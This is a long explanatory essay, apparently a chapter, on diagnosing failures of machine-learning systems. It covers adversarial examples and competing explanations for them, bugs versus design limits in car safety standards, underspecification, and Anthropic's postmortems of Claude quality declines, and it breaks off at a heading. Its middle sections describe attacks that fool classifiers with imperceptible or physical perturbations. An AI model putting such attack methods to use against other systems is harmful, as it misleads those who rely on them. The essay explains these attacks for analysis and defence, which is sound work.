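Some philosophers who write about medical AI make a different claim, that learned systems will make mistakes nobody can reasonably be expected to foresee. They call a mistake a strange error if it results from a change to the input that people wouldn't notice or would think irrelevant, and if anyone who knew the right answer would find the mistake wildly wrong. The philosopher Paul Humphreys imagined a man who is almost always right about pictures of cubes, but occasionally says a cube is a hippopotamus.

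Strange errors can happen without anyone intending them. ImageNet-A is a collection of ordinary photographs that researchers chose because classifiers get them badly wrong. A system trained to recognise hundreds of neurological conditions might report meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour because of some obscure pattern in the scan.

The argument is that to foresee an error of this kind, someone would have to know which inputs cause it or what the wrong answer will be. People can't pick out the inputs, because the differences that matter are invisible to them or look irrelevant. They can't guess the wrong answer, because the model may represent similarity very differently from the way people do. A person who misidentifies an elephant might call it a hippopotamus, but a model's second choice after "cube" could be almost anything. Until someone develops a theory of what triggers these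 errors, nobody can anticipate what they will be or how serious. It would therefore be unfair to blame people for not foreseeing them, and those harmed should be able to get compensation without proving that someone was at fault.

Engineers can still measure how often such errors occur, but only for images like those they test. If 3,000 test images produce no strange error, the true rate for similar images is probably below one in 1,000, since a system with that rate would pass the test only about 5% of the time. The rate also doesn't measure how bad the errors are. A system that gets 990 diagnoses in 1,000 right could do more harm than a doctor who gets 950 right, if the system's ten mistakes are far from the correct diagnosis and the doctor's fifty are close to it.

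The argument seems sound, but it concerns prediction, and a failure that nobody could have predicted may be easy to explain afterwards. Before the failure, an engineer would have to find one dangerous image among an enormous number of possible ones. If someone saved the image, she can afterwards rerun the model with parts of it changed. For example, nobody foresaw emergent misalignment, but researchers explained a good part of it within months.

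Explaining one error may also help people predict others. If the engineer establishes that the shadow of a road sign made the car brake, she can test the model on other signs at other times of day. The argument allows for this, since it holds only until there is a theory of what triggers strange errors. It therefore assumes that people may come to explain such errors, and gives no reason to think they are inexplicable.

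### Adversarial examples and linearity

The strange errors that researchers have studied most come from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err, although a person would still classify them correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda by roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, and the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes attacks using physical objects, where the changes are visible but look harmless. Stickers made a recognition system mistake a stop sign for a yield sign, and patterned glasses made another system identify a man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time.

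An image altered to fool one network often fools another with a different design and different training images, and the second network often gives the same wrong label. Researchers had suspected that neural networks were too non-linear, so that their outputs varied unpredictably between training examples, or that they had memorised chance features of their training data. Neither idea explains this well, because networks that differ in design and training data should make different mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the cause had been "a mystery", and argued that the networks were too linear.

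Consider the simplest possible model, which multiplies each of the *n* numbers in an image by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker may change each number by at most *ε*. If he raises every number with a positive weight and lowers every number with a negative one, all the changes push the total the same way. The total moves by

*ε* × *m* × *n*,

where *m* is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. With *ε* = 0.007 and *m* = 0.01, the total moves by 10.5, which could easily reverse a decision. If the changes had random signs, most of them would cancel out. The total would typically move by an amount nearer to *ε* × *m* × √*n*, or about 0.03. This is why a model can ignore ordinary graininess in a photograph but not a change of the same size that someone has aligned with its weights.

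The calculation is also relevant to Yampolskiy's argument. The error can be explained in one line, even though all 150,000 numbers contribute to it and none matters much alone.

Neural networks are not linear, but engineers build them largely from parts that behave almost linearly, because this makes training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected the same attack to work on them. Their method calculates whether raising each number in the image would increase the loss, then changes every number by *ε* in the direction that increases it. On images of handwritten digits, with *ε* at a quarter of the range from black to white, one network got 89.4% of the altered images wrong and was on average 97.6% confident in its mistakes. A purely linear model that told 3s from 7s got 1.6% of the original images wrong and 99% of the altered ones, so these failures don't require extreme non-linearity.

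Training the network on altered images as well as ordinary ones reduced its error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Control networks trained on images with random noise of the same size as the alterations still got 86% to 90% of the altered images wrong. This fits the idea that the direction of the change matters more than its size.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" proposes that images altered to fool one network often fool others because different networks all come to resemble the same linear classifier. In one test, two simpler models classified images that had been altered to fool a deep network. When the deep network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same label 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to examples it has learned. The paper acknowledges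 that linearity doesn't account for all of the deep network's mistakes or all of those shared between models.

The explanation is also incomplete, because it describes how tiny changes can add up but not why training would give so much weight to faint patterns that people don't use to recognise things.

### Patterns that predict well but break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed that networks use these faint patterns because they help with classification. Suppose a classifier has to tell dogs (*y* = 1) from cats (*y* = −1). A feature is any calculation *f* that turns an image into a number, and it is useful if *y* × *f*(image) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker makes the most harmful change allowed to each image. A useful feature that is not robust is called non-robust,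 or fragile. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on unaltered images, so nothing in it favors robust features over fragile ones.

To test this, the researchers took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each photograph imperceptibly until a standard classifier gave it a different label, chosen at random. They replaced each correct label with the new one, so the collection looked mislabelled to a person, with a dog labelled as a cat, for example. Then they trained a new classifier on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

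The new classifier got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training. If the alterations had been meaningless, it should have got about 10% right by guessing, so it had apparently learned something true about cats from altered pictures of dogs and aeroplanes.

In a published reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Gabriel Goh suspected that the alterations had also shifted some robust features slightly towards the new label, and he found that this could account for a small part of the accuracy. Another version of the experiment guards against this by basing the new label on the original class, so that every dog, for example, is relabelled as a cat. A classifier that learned what dogs look like would then call real dogs cats and score badly, but the new classifier still got 43.7% right.

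Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks, and a new classifier couldn't learn anything useful from them. Some attacks must therefore exploit something other than fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that fragile features are one cause. Nakkiran's result supports their account of transfer, that networks share a weakness when they have learned the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this account with five network designs. Attacks on the original classifier most often fooled the designs that learned most from the mislabelled images.

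### Real patterns or artifacts of the method

Buckner, a philosopher, suggests that these fragile features may be artifacts, which the method of observation produces from a certain kind of input. Researchers had tended to assume that anything in the data is either signal or noise, and artifacts are neither. The mislabelled-image experiment shows that at least some fragile features aren't noise, because noise wouldn't help a classifier with new photographs.

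An artifact can be useful for making predictions. A lens flare in a photograph indicates where the light was coming from, although its shape depends partly on the lens. During a stay in Germany, Buckner got a visual migraine whenever he cycled through a particular forest on a sunny day, and he got them nowhere else. The shimmering pattern he saw was a perfect sign that he was in the forest, even though it wasn't part of it.

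A pattern may be real even if people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to humans. Likewise, a network that labels an altered image of a panda as a gibbon may be responding to a feature that gibbons really have. So researchers can't rely on predictive success or human judgement to tell real patterns from artifacts, and Buckner concludes that they need a theory of the artifacts that neural networks produce.

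People may not be as blind to these patterns as the argument requires. Buckner reports an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which people saw images that looked like nonsense but had been labelled with confidence by classifiers. When asked to choose the label a computer would give, they did much better than chance for most kinds of image. But many of these images contained visible shapes, so the result may not extend to changes as faint as those in the panda photograph.

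Buckner himself raises a more serious complication, which is that what counts as an artifact depends on the purpose. The director J. J. Abrams wanted the lens flares in his *Star Trek* films, so there they were part of the intended image. Whether a feature is an artifact probably matters more to scientists than to someone investigating a failure. A biologist who uses a network to study proteins needs to know whether its features belong to the proteins. An engineer can establish that the classifier relied on a faint pattern and that an attacker reversed it, which explains the mistake whether the pattern is real or an artifact. But she couldn't explain why the pattern had been a good guide on ordinary images, and hence when it might stop being one.

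Buckner doesn't claim that people will never understand fragile features. Networks that generate images used to leave a faint checkerboard pattern on them. Researchers traced the pattern to the step size the networks used when enlarging an image and how it interacted with the data, and could then reduce it. For fragile features, Buckner suggests finding out which design choices produce which kinds, and checking whether very different methods find the same ones. He also suggests intervening on a feature, which could help show whether it comes from the network or from the world.

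In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues in effect carried out the check with different methods. They made some image datasets that contained only robust features, extracted from a classifier trained to resist attacks, and others that contained only fragile features, extracted from an ordinary classifier. They then trained models on each kind of dataset with three methods that don't use labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. The models trained on robust features did nearly as well as models trained on the original images, but those trained on fragile features were hardly usable. Attacks built against models trained with one method also rarely worked on models trained with another. Li and colleagues concluded that fragile features are shortcuts, each tied to one way of training.

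This is some evidence that they are artifacts, but it isn't strong. A shortcut can be a real pattern that is useful for one task and not for others, like the snow behind a wolf. And if several methods all miss a pattern, they may share a limitation, as human observers do when they look at plumage. Agreement between different methods is therefore stronger evidence for a real pattern than disagreement is against one.

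### Superposition

Researchers have more recently looked for the cause in how a network stores what it has learned. At any stage of its calculation, a network represents an image as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many think that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so some overlap. This arrangement, called superposition, lets a network store many more features than it otherwise could, but activating one feature slightly activates others.

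Suppose feature *i* is active to the degree *aᵢ* and has the direction **v**ᵢ, with length 1. When the network reads off feature *j*, it gets

*aⱼ* + Σ *aᵢ* (**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ),

where the sum covers all the other features. On a normal image most features are inactive, so the sum is small. An attacker can activate many features a little at the same time. If 1,000 features each overlap with *j* by 0.05, and he activates each to the degree 0.02, they add 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1 to the reading, as if feature *j* were fully present. The changes to the image would look like noise, because the 1,000 features may have nothing to do with one another.

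*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that in small artificial networks, vulnerability to attack rose along with superposition, but it is "hesitant to speculate" about how much this mattered in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025) make a bolder case in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When they made each feature appear less often in the data, the networks stored more features per dimension and vulnerability mostly rose, though it dipped where features lay in opposite pairs. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. But the resistant networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

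The evidence is less direct for ResNet18, a real image classifier, because nobody can measure its superposition. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, the tool OpenAI's researchers used to find the "toxic persona" feature, and took a more accurate reconstruction of the network's activity as a sign of less superposition. Reconstructions were more accurate for versions of ResNet18 that were more resistant to attack. In the last stage of the original network, the stronger of two attacks also activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images did, which fits the idea that an attacker activates many features at once.

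Gorton and Lewis can't think of any reason why resistant networks would be easier to reconstruct, other than that they have less superposition. Even if resistant networks do have less superposition, superposition may not be what made the ordinary network vulnerable. A network trained to resist attacks may drop its fragile features. It would then have fewer features to store and so less superposition, but it would have become resistant because it lost the fragile features, which is the reason Ilyas and colleagues gave.

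Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used superposition to predict what an attack should look like. They trained small networks to sort inputs into, for example, 30 classes through a layer with only 10 dimensions. From the overlaps between classes, they calculated the most effective change to an input and compared it with the change a standard attack program found. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, versus 0 for random changes.

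This match is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because the networks in this test were linear. In any linear network, the most effective alteration follows directly from the weights, so Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation predicts the same direction. Superposition adds a reason why an attack that turns class A into class B should also alter inputs that belong to classes C and D. If the classes didn't overlap, changing those inputs wouldn't help the attacker.

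Stevinson and colleagues also found that attacks transferred between networks only 5% of the time when the networks arranged their features differently, but up to 98% when the arrangements were alike. Linearity could explain this too, since networks with similar weights should have similar weaknesses. But superposition helps explain why the arrangements become alike, because correlations in the training data limit how a network can pack its features. The researchers also report the predicted structure in attacks on image classifiers, after adding a narrow layer that forces features to overlap. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

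### Several explanations and how to separate them

A single adversarial example is one of the better-explained failures of learned systems. Its trigger is known exactly, because somebody put it there, and removing it restores the right answer. Researchers still disagree about why networks in general are so vulnerable to these examples. Gorton and Lewis write that there is "no consensus on the fundamental mechanism", more than ten years after Goodfellow and colleagues proposed one.

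Adversarial examples are closer to an open case than a mystery. They aren't an anomaly, because the evidence doesn't conflict with every known mechanism. They differ from the braking case, where the engineer expects only one candidate explanation to be right, because here all of the candidates could be. The data may contain faint patterns that predict the label, the network may store them in overlapping directions, and nearly linear processing may let small changes to them add up. Nakkiran's examples suggest that different attacks may also have different causes, so adversarial examples, like fever, may have no single cause. There could also be explanations nobody has thought of yet, since partial support for these three doesn't show that the list is complete.

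Researchers could still find out how much each mechanism contributes. One way would be to use artificial images, so that they know which patterns predict the label and how faint those patterns are. They would make one set of images with faint predictive patterns and another with only strong ones. On each set they would train a narrow network, which has to let its features overlap, and a wide network that they force to keep its features at right angles. If fragile features and superposition could each cause vulnerability independently, they would predict different results:

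| Network | Images with faint predictive patterns | Images with only strong patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, with overlapping features | Both explanations predict that attacks succeed | Only superposition predicts that attacks succeed |
| Wide, with no overlap | Only fragile features predict that attacks succeed | Neither predicts that attacks succeed |

The experiments on small networks suggest that overlap alone can be enough, as in the upper right of the table. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the lower left, because their classifiers may well have used superposition. If attacks succeeded in the lower right, there would have to be a third cause. Nearly linear processing would be the obvious candidate, and the researchers could test it by repeating the experiment with less linear networks.

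Researchers could also vary the mislabelled-image experiment by altering images to fool the narrow network, relabelling them as the target class, and training the wide network on them. The wide network should learn to recognise that class in ordinary images if the alterations contain real patterns from it, but should learn little if they only exploit overlaps inside the narrow network.

This is much harder to do with photographs and full-sized classifiers. Nobody has a complete list of the patterns in photographs that predict their labels, and Gorton and Lewis know of no way to control superposition in a real model. The narrow layer that Stevinson and colleagues add is a partial solution, but it limits how much information can reach the output. If a classifier with a narrower layer is easier to fool, that could be because its features overlap more or because it has lost information that would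 have helped it resist the attack.

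## How a bug differs from an inherent property of the system

Two of the papers on adversarial examples have titles that begin "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs", meaning that an attacker can fool a classifier even when its code does what the programmers intended. The engineer in the braking case needs to find out whether her car's code also did what its programmers intended. If a bug caused the braking, she can correct the code and keep the design. If correct code would have braked too, the team must change the design or accept some needless braking.

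A bug is a mistake in implementing a design, and it can be fixed without changing the design. An inherent property is a tendency to fail that remains even when the design is implemented correctly. Suppose a car's design sets the confidence threshold for reporting an object at 0.4, but a programmer types 0.04. The car would brake for many faint patterns, and correcting the number would stop this, so it is a bug. But if the threshold is 0.4 as designed and the car brakes because the model gives a shadow a confidence of 0.46, the braking is an inherent property of that model with that threshold.

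Calling a failure a bug or an inherent property doesn't imply that anyone has explained it. Engineers can understand an inherent property well and take months to trace a bug. An inherent property isn't necessarily permanent either, since a different design may not have it.

### What counts as the design

Engineers can compare a conventional program's code with a written specification, but a learned component rarely has a complete one. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of software that detects pedestrians. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which excludes people in wheelchairs. "Person" would include them, but nobody can define a person in terms of pixels. The training images have to supply what the words leave unclear, so Delseny and colleagues conclude that engineers must treat the dataset as part of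 the specification.

Whether a learned system's failure is a bug or an inherent property can depend on what counts as the specification. Suppose the people who labelled the training images marked a few hundred shadows as obstacles by mistake, and the model learned to report shadows as obstacles. The labels contain a bug if the specification is the labelling instructions, but if it is the dataset, the model is behaving as specified. Both descriptions are accurate, and the repair is the same. An engineer who calls something a bug should therefore say which document or dataset she is comparing it with.

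Requirements for learned components are also often set as maximum error rates, so a single wrong output may not violate them. Suppose a car's perception component may report a phantom object in at most one image in 10,000, and the camera takes ten images a second. A phantom that lasts one second affects ten images, so the car could brake for a phantom about once every 2.8 hours while perception still met its requirement. Each time, the car would have failed, because it must not brake hard for nothing. But no component would have violated its requirement, and the mistake might be in the chosen rate.

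### Malfunctions and functional insufficiencies

Car makers use separate safety standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for the two kinds of failure. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning behaviour, which it defines as "failure or unintended behavior of an item with respect to its design intent" (quoted in Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). ISO (2018) includes random hardware failures, such as a chip wearing out, and systematic failures, such as those caused by programming mistakes. Koopman and Widen point out the implicit assumption that a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent.

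That assumption can be false for a car that has to interpret its surroundings. ISO (2022) warns in the introduction to the other standard, ISO 21448, that such a system can behave hazardously without any of the faults that ISO 26262 addresses, and that this is particularly relevant to machine learning. ISO attributes this behaviour to functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits of technical capability that lead to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition in the driving scenario activates them. If a shadow caused the braking, the model's tendency to mistake shadows for objects was the functional insufficiency and the road sign's shadow was part of the triggering condition.

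Hand-written software can have functional insufficiencies too. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, study a planner that calculates a car's trajectories by numerical optimisation. For simplicity, their design gives the planner one estimate of the road's grip, with a margin of error, for the whole area the car could reach in the next six seconds. If the grip on a patch of ice fell outside that margin, the planner might allow too little braking distance, even though all its code was working as intended.

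A company can also design the unsafe behaviour deliberately. Koopman and Widen mention a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which broke traffic law and led to a safety recall. The software followed its design, so this wasn't a bug in the sense used here, although regulators treated it as a defect.

ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, which would put them under ISO 26262, but it keeps them separate because they need different measures. Engineers can look for a malfunction by checking the system against its specification, but this won't reveal a gap in the specification itself.

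To find such gaps, engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They test the known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown hazardous ones, for example through long test drives and simulation. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe how the search continues after release, when problems found on the road lead to further analysis and changes.

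A team can know of a scenario that nobody has explained. After the braking incident, the team knows that its car may brake on that road on a clear afternoon, and can add the road to its tests. But until the engineer finds the trigger, a fix that stops the braking on that road could leave the same failure in thousands of other places.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to cover their functional insufficiencies. It also adds a model of what causes errors in AI systems, and guidance on managing datasets and setting safety requirements for AI components. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a first step is to decide which parts of a system ISO 26262 can cover unchanged.

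The new document doesn't settle how often an AI component may be wrong. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the document assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. In the earlier example, the engineer would still have to justify allowing one phantom in 10,000 images. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) considers ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning, but finds that current standards don't fully cover the limitations of neural networks. ISO already lists the document for revision.

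### Four tests

The standards assume that an engineer can work out which kind of failure she has. One way is to change one part of the system at a time and see whether the failure remains.

| What she changes | If the failure remains | If the failure disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The code that runs the model, rewritten from the design | The cause is more likely to be in the weights, the data or the design | The original code, or a tool it relied on, probably had a bug |
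| The hardware | A defect in the original hardware is unlikely | The chip, its compiler or its rounding of numbers may have played a part |
| The random seed, in a new training run | The data, the network's design or the training code probably favours the failure | The failure may have depended on chance in the first run |
| The training data, with more relevant examples | The labels, the network's design or the sensor may be the limit | The original data probably had a gap |

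For the first test, a second team writes a new program from the design documents, loads the same weights and runs it on the saved images. If the phantom object remains, the original program is less likely to be at fault. But both teams may have misread the same ambiguous sentence or used the same faulty library. The test also misses bugs in the training program. If that program loaded some of the images upside down, the error has already affected the weights, and even a bug-free new program for running the model will reproduce the failure.

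Changing the hardware usually also changes the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip. It may also change how numbers are rounded. Suppose the model gives the shadow a confidence of 0.4001 on one chip and 0.3999 on another. With a threshold of 0.4, the phantom disappears on the second chip, though neither chip is defective. The engineer can avoid wrongly blaming the first chip by testing many images with shadows. If phantoms appear equally often on both chips but on slightly different images, the hardware isn't the main cause.

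The other two tests involve retraining. Delseny and colleagues divide the error of a trained model into three parts, which helps to show what retraining can and can't remove. Let *f* be the function the model should have learned, *h*\* the closest function that a network of this design can compute, *ĥ* the best function obtainable from the training data, and *h*′ the function that training actually found. For a single image *x*, the error is

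*h*′(*x*) − *f*(*x*) = [*h*\*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)] + [*ĥ*(*x*) − *h*\*(*x*)] + [*h*′(*x*) − *ĥ*(*x*)].

The first bracket is the approximation error, which only a different network design can remove. The second is the estimation error, which arises because the training data is only a sample, so more data should reduce it. The last is the optimisation error, which arises because training didn't find the best function available. A new run with another seed may change it.

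Suppose a shadow should get a confidence of 0 but gets 0.46, of which 0.05 is approximation error, 0.30 is estimation error and 0.11 is optimisation error. A new run that removed all the optimisation error would give 0.35, which is below the threshold, so the car would no longer brake. Most of the error would remain, and a darker shadow might set off the brakes again, but the engineer might conclude that the first run had just been unlucky. Nobody can measure the three parts separately in a large network, because *h*\* and *ĥ* are unknown. However, the engineer can compare the model's confidence before and after retraining, as well as checking whether the car brakes.

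Adding data can mislead her too, because training on more images is also a new run. If half of all seeds produce a model that mistakes shadows for objects, a single retrained copy has an even chance of being free of the problem even if the extra images did nothing. She needs to compare several runs with the extra images against several without them.

Even if the extra images stop the braking, their absence was not necessarily a bug. It was a bug if the data plan called for images with a low sun and somebody forgot to include them, but a gap in the specification if the plan never mentioned a low sun. The experiment gives the same result in both cases, so the engineer has to read the plan to tell which it was.

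### Equally good models that fail differently

A random seed is a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. Two runs with different seeds can implement the same design correctly but still produce models that fail in different ways.

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data but behave differently elsewhere. The researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs but differed much more on some degraded photographs, such as pixelated ones. Models that detected eye disease likewise varied more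 on images from a type of camera missing from their training data.

McCoy, Min and Linzen found a larger difference in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020). They trained the language model BERT 100 times, with different seeds, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers also tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

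If a team trains two copies of a model from the same design and only one has a particular failure, the failure is a property of that copy's weights. It isn't a bug, because both copies are correct results of the design, and it isn't inherent in the design, because the design can also produce a copy without it. The design's weakness is that it leaves the behaviour to chance. The team could train several copies and keep the best one, but only if it has a test for the failure, which it may not think of until the failure has happened.

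D'Amour and colleagues distinguished underspecification from cases where a misleading clue, such as the snow behind the wolves, improves the score on the test data. In those cases, nearly every well-trained copy should rely on the clue, so changing the random seed would make little difference.

Later work suggests that differences between runs can look larger than they are. In *Calibrated Chaos* (2023), Keller Jordan argued that for standard image classifiers, much of the variation in test scores comes from the limited size of the test set, and that the runs would score almost equally well on an endless supply of similar images. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models and found that they developed in much the same way, apart from a few outliers.

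These results don't contradict D'Amour and colleagues, who found the largest differences on unusual inputs. Two copies with similar overall accuracy can still fail on different images. If a retrained model no longer brakes for the saved image, it may just be making its mistakes on other images instead.

### Claude's three overlapping bugs

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude language models began complaining about poor answers. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so some bad answers are expected, and at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from the normal variation in feedback. The company eventually traced the decline to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic, 2025).

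On 5 August, a routing bug began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed work among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

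On 25 August Anthropic also introduced a configuration error on its servers with TPUs, chips designed by Google for machine learning. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (pieces of text) that didn't belong, so an English answer might contain Thai characters. At about the same time, a change to the software that selects tokens exposed a bug in the TPU compiler.

The three bugs affected different models and platforms at different rates, which made the decline look random. Anthropic's regular tests missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the engineers didn't immediately connect the jump to a routine change made the same day.

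Engineers noticed the effect of the compiler bug as early as December 2024, when the software on the TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero instead of choosing it. They added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The models calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler could convert some operations to 32-bit numbers to make them faster.

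Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005. The 16-bit format rounds both to about 0.4004, so they tie, whereas the 32-bit format keeps them distinct. Two steps of the program may then identify different tokens as the most probable. In Anthropic's software, this kind of mismatch sometimes removed the most probable token.

A compiler setting that was on by default permitted the extra precision, so the behaviour the engineers had called a bug was what the compiler's designers intended. But Anthropic's software still wasn't choosing tokens as Anthropic intended. As with the mislabelled shadows, whether this counts as a bug depends on whose design one compares it with.

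In late August Anthropic rewrote the token-selection code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which it thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k, a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. The method is designed to be slightly inaccurate about the least probable of these tokens so that it runs faster, and those errors are an inherent property. The bug was that in certain configurations the method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

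The compiler bug illustrates how some of the four tests work. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, which was strong evidence that the cause wasn't in Claude's weights. It didn't show that the TPU chips were defective, because the compiler was different too. The failure also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on. An engineer who turned on those tools and saw correct results might have thought the bug was gone. The December workaround had misled people similarly, by removing the symptom without fixing the fault in approximate top-k.

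Anthropic switched to an exact method, which avoids the fault. It confirmed that the bug had affected its Haiku 3.5 model and found user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. It couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, so it's unclear whether that model was affected, but it undid the change there as a precaution. Anthropic doesn't explain why servers configured for long texts gave worse answers to short requests. Sending short requests to those servers was a bug, but the worse answers may have been an inherent property of the servers' configuration.

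Outsiders can't check how Anthropic routed its requests. The evidence for the compiler bug is better, because Anthropic gave the compiler's engineers a short program that reproduced it.

### Claude Code in 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic again blamed three overlapping changes. Willison (2026), an outside developer commenting on it in a post of the same title, concluded that the complaints were justified and that the fault lay in the software around the models rather than the models. By the definitions used here, only one of the three changes contained a bug.

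On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level from "high" to "medium" because some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. The company's tests had shown slightly worse results at the medium setting. The software worked as designed throughout, but Anthropic called the reduction the wrong trade-off and restored the higher default on 7 April.

A change to Claude Code on 26 March introduced the bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was meant to delete its older reasoning once. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, which made it forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made the problem hard for Anthropic's engineers to reproduce. They corrected the code on 10 April without changing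 the design.

On 16 April Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions that limited the length of its messages. The program passed the instruction to the model correctly, so this was closer to what ISO 21448 calls an insufficiency of specification than to a bug. Weeks of tests had revealed no problem, but the engineers later removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did, using a wider range of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the line on 20 April. The drop could be chance if they ran many tests, and Anthropic gives no margin of error, but it appeared in two different models, which makes chance less likely.

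Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that many users were not reassured. Some doubted that Anthropic had fixed everything, while others suspected that it was short of computing power and had made Claude Code worse to conserve it. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but insisted that the problems had specific technical causes, which it had documented in full.

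Both claims could be true. The deletion bug doesn't fit the users' suspicion well, because it also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored work and probably made users reach their usage limits sooner. The lower reasoning default fits better, since less reasoning uses less computing power. Anthropic says it made that change because of long waits, and that it also helped users stay within their limits. Its account shows what changed, but outsiders would need internal records to know how much the company's costs influenced the decision.

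Nolan cites the head of a security company whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, compared with 3% in Anthropic's test. Anthropic measured the effect of one instruction, while the security team measured overall quality by defects, security problems and completed tasks, so the gap between the figures doesn't show that there was a fourth cause. Nolan also cites another company, Veracode, which found security weaknesses in 52% of coding tasks with Anthropic's newest model and 51% with an older one. The newer result is only slightly worse, and a comparison of two models can't show whether Claude Code got worse with the same model.

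Anthropic's earlier conduct gave users some reason to distrust it. According to Nolan, the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises it for taking seven weeks to explain the decline. But a late explanation can still be correct, and users could check part of this one. While the lower default was in force, they could set reasoning back to "high" and compare results on the same tasks. After 20 April, they could repeat tasks that had gone badly, using the corrected version with the same model and setting. If the results were still consistently worse than before March, Anthropic's three changes would not be the whole explanation.

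## Finding which part of a perception-and-planning pipeline caused a failure

To find out whether a car's perception component caused a failure, an engineer has to replace it with a better one and see whether the failure still occurs. She can't test it by removing it, because planning needs an object list and the car would fail for a new reason. Removal did work for Claude Code's instructions, where Anthropic's engineers found out what individual lines did by removing them and measuring the results.

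She needs a test of this kind because faults in different components can look the same from outside. A car may run into the one in front because perception didn't detect it, prediction didn't forecast that it would stop, planning scheduled the slowdown too late, or control applied the brakes too late. Reading the messages doesn't always show which component was at fault. If a predicted path is wrong, the mistake may have started in prediction or in the object list that prediction received.

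### Replacing components with perfect ones

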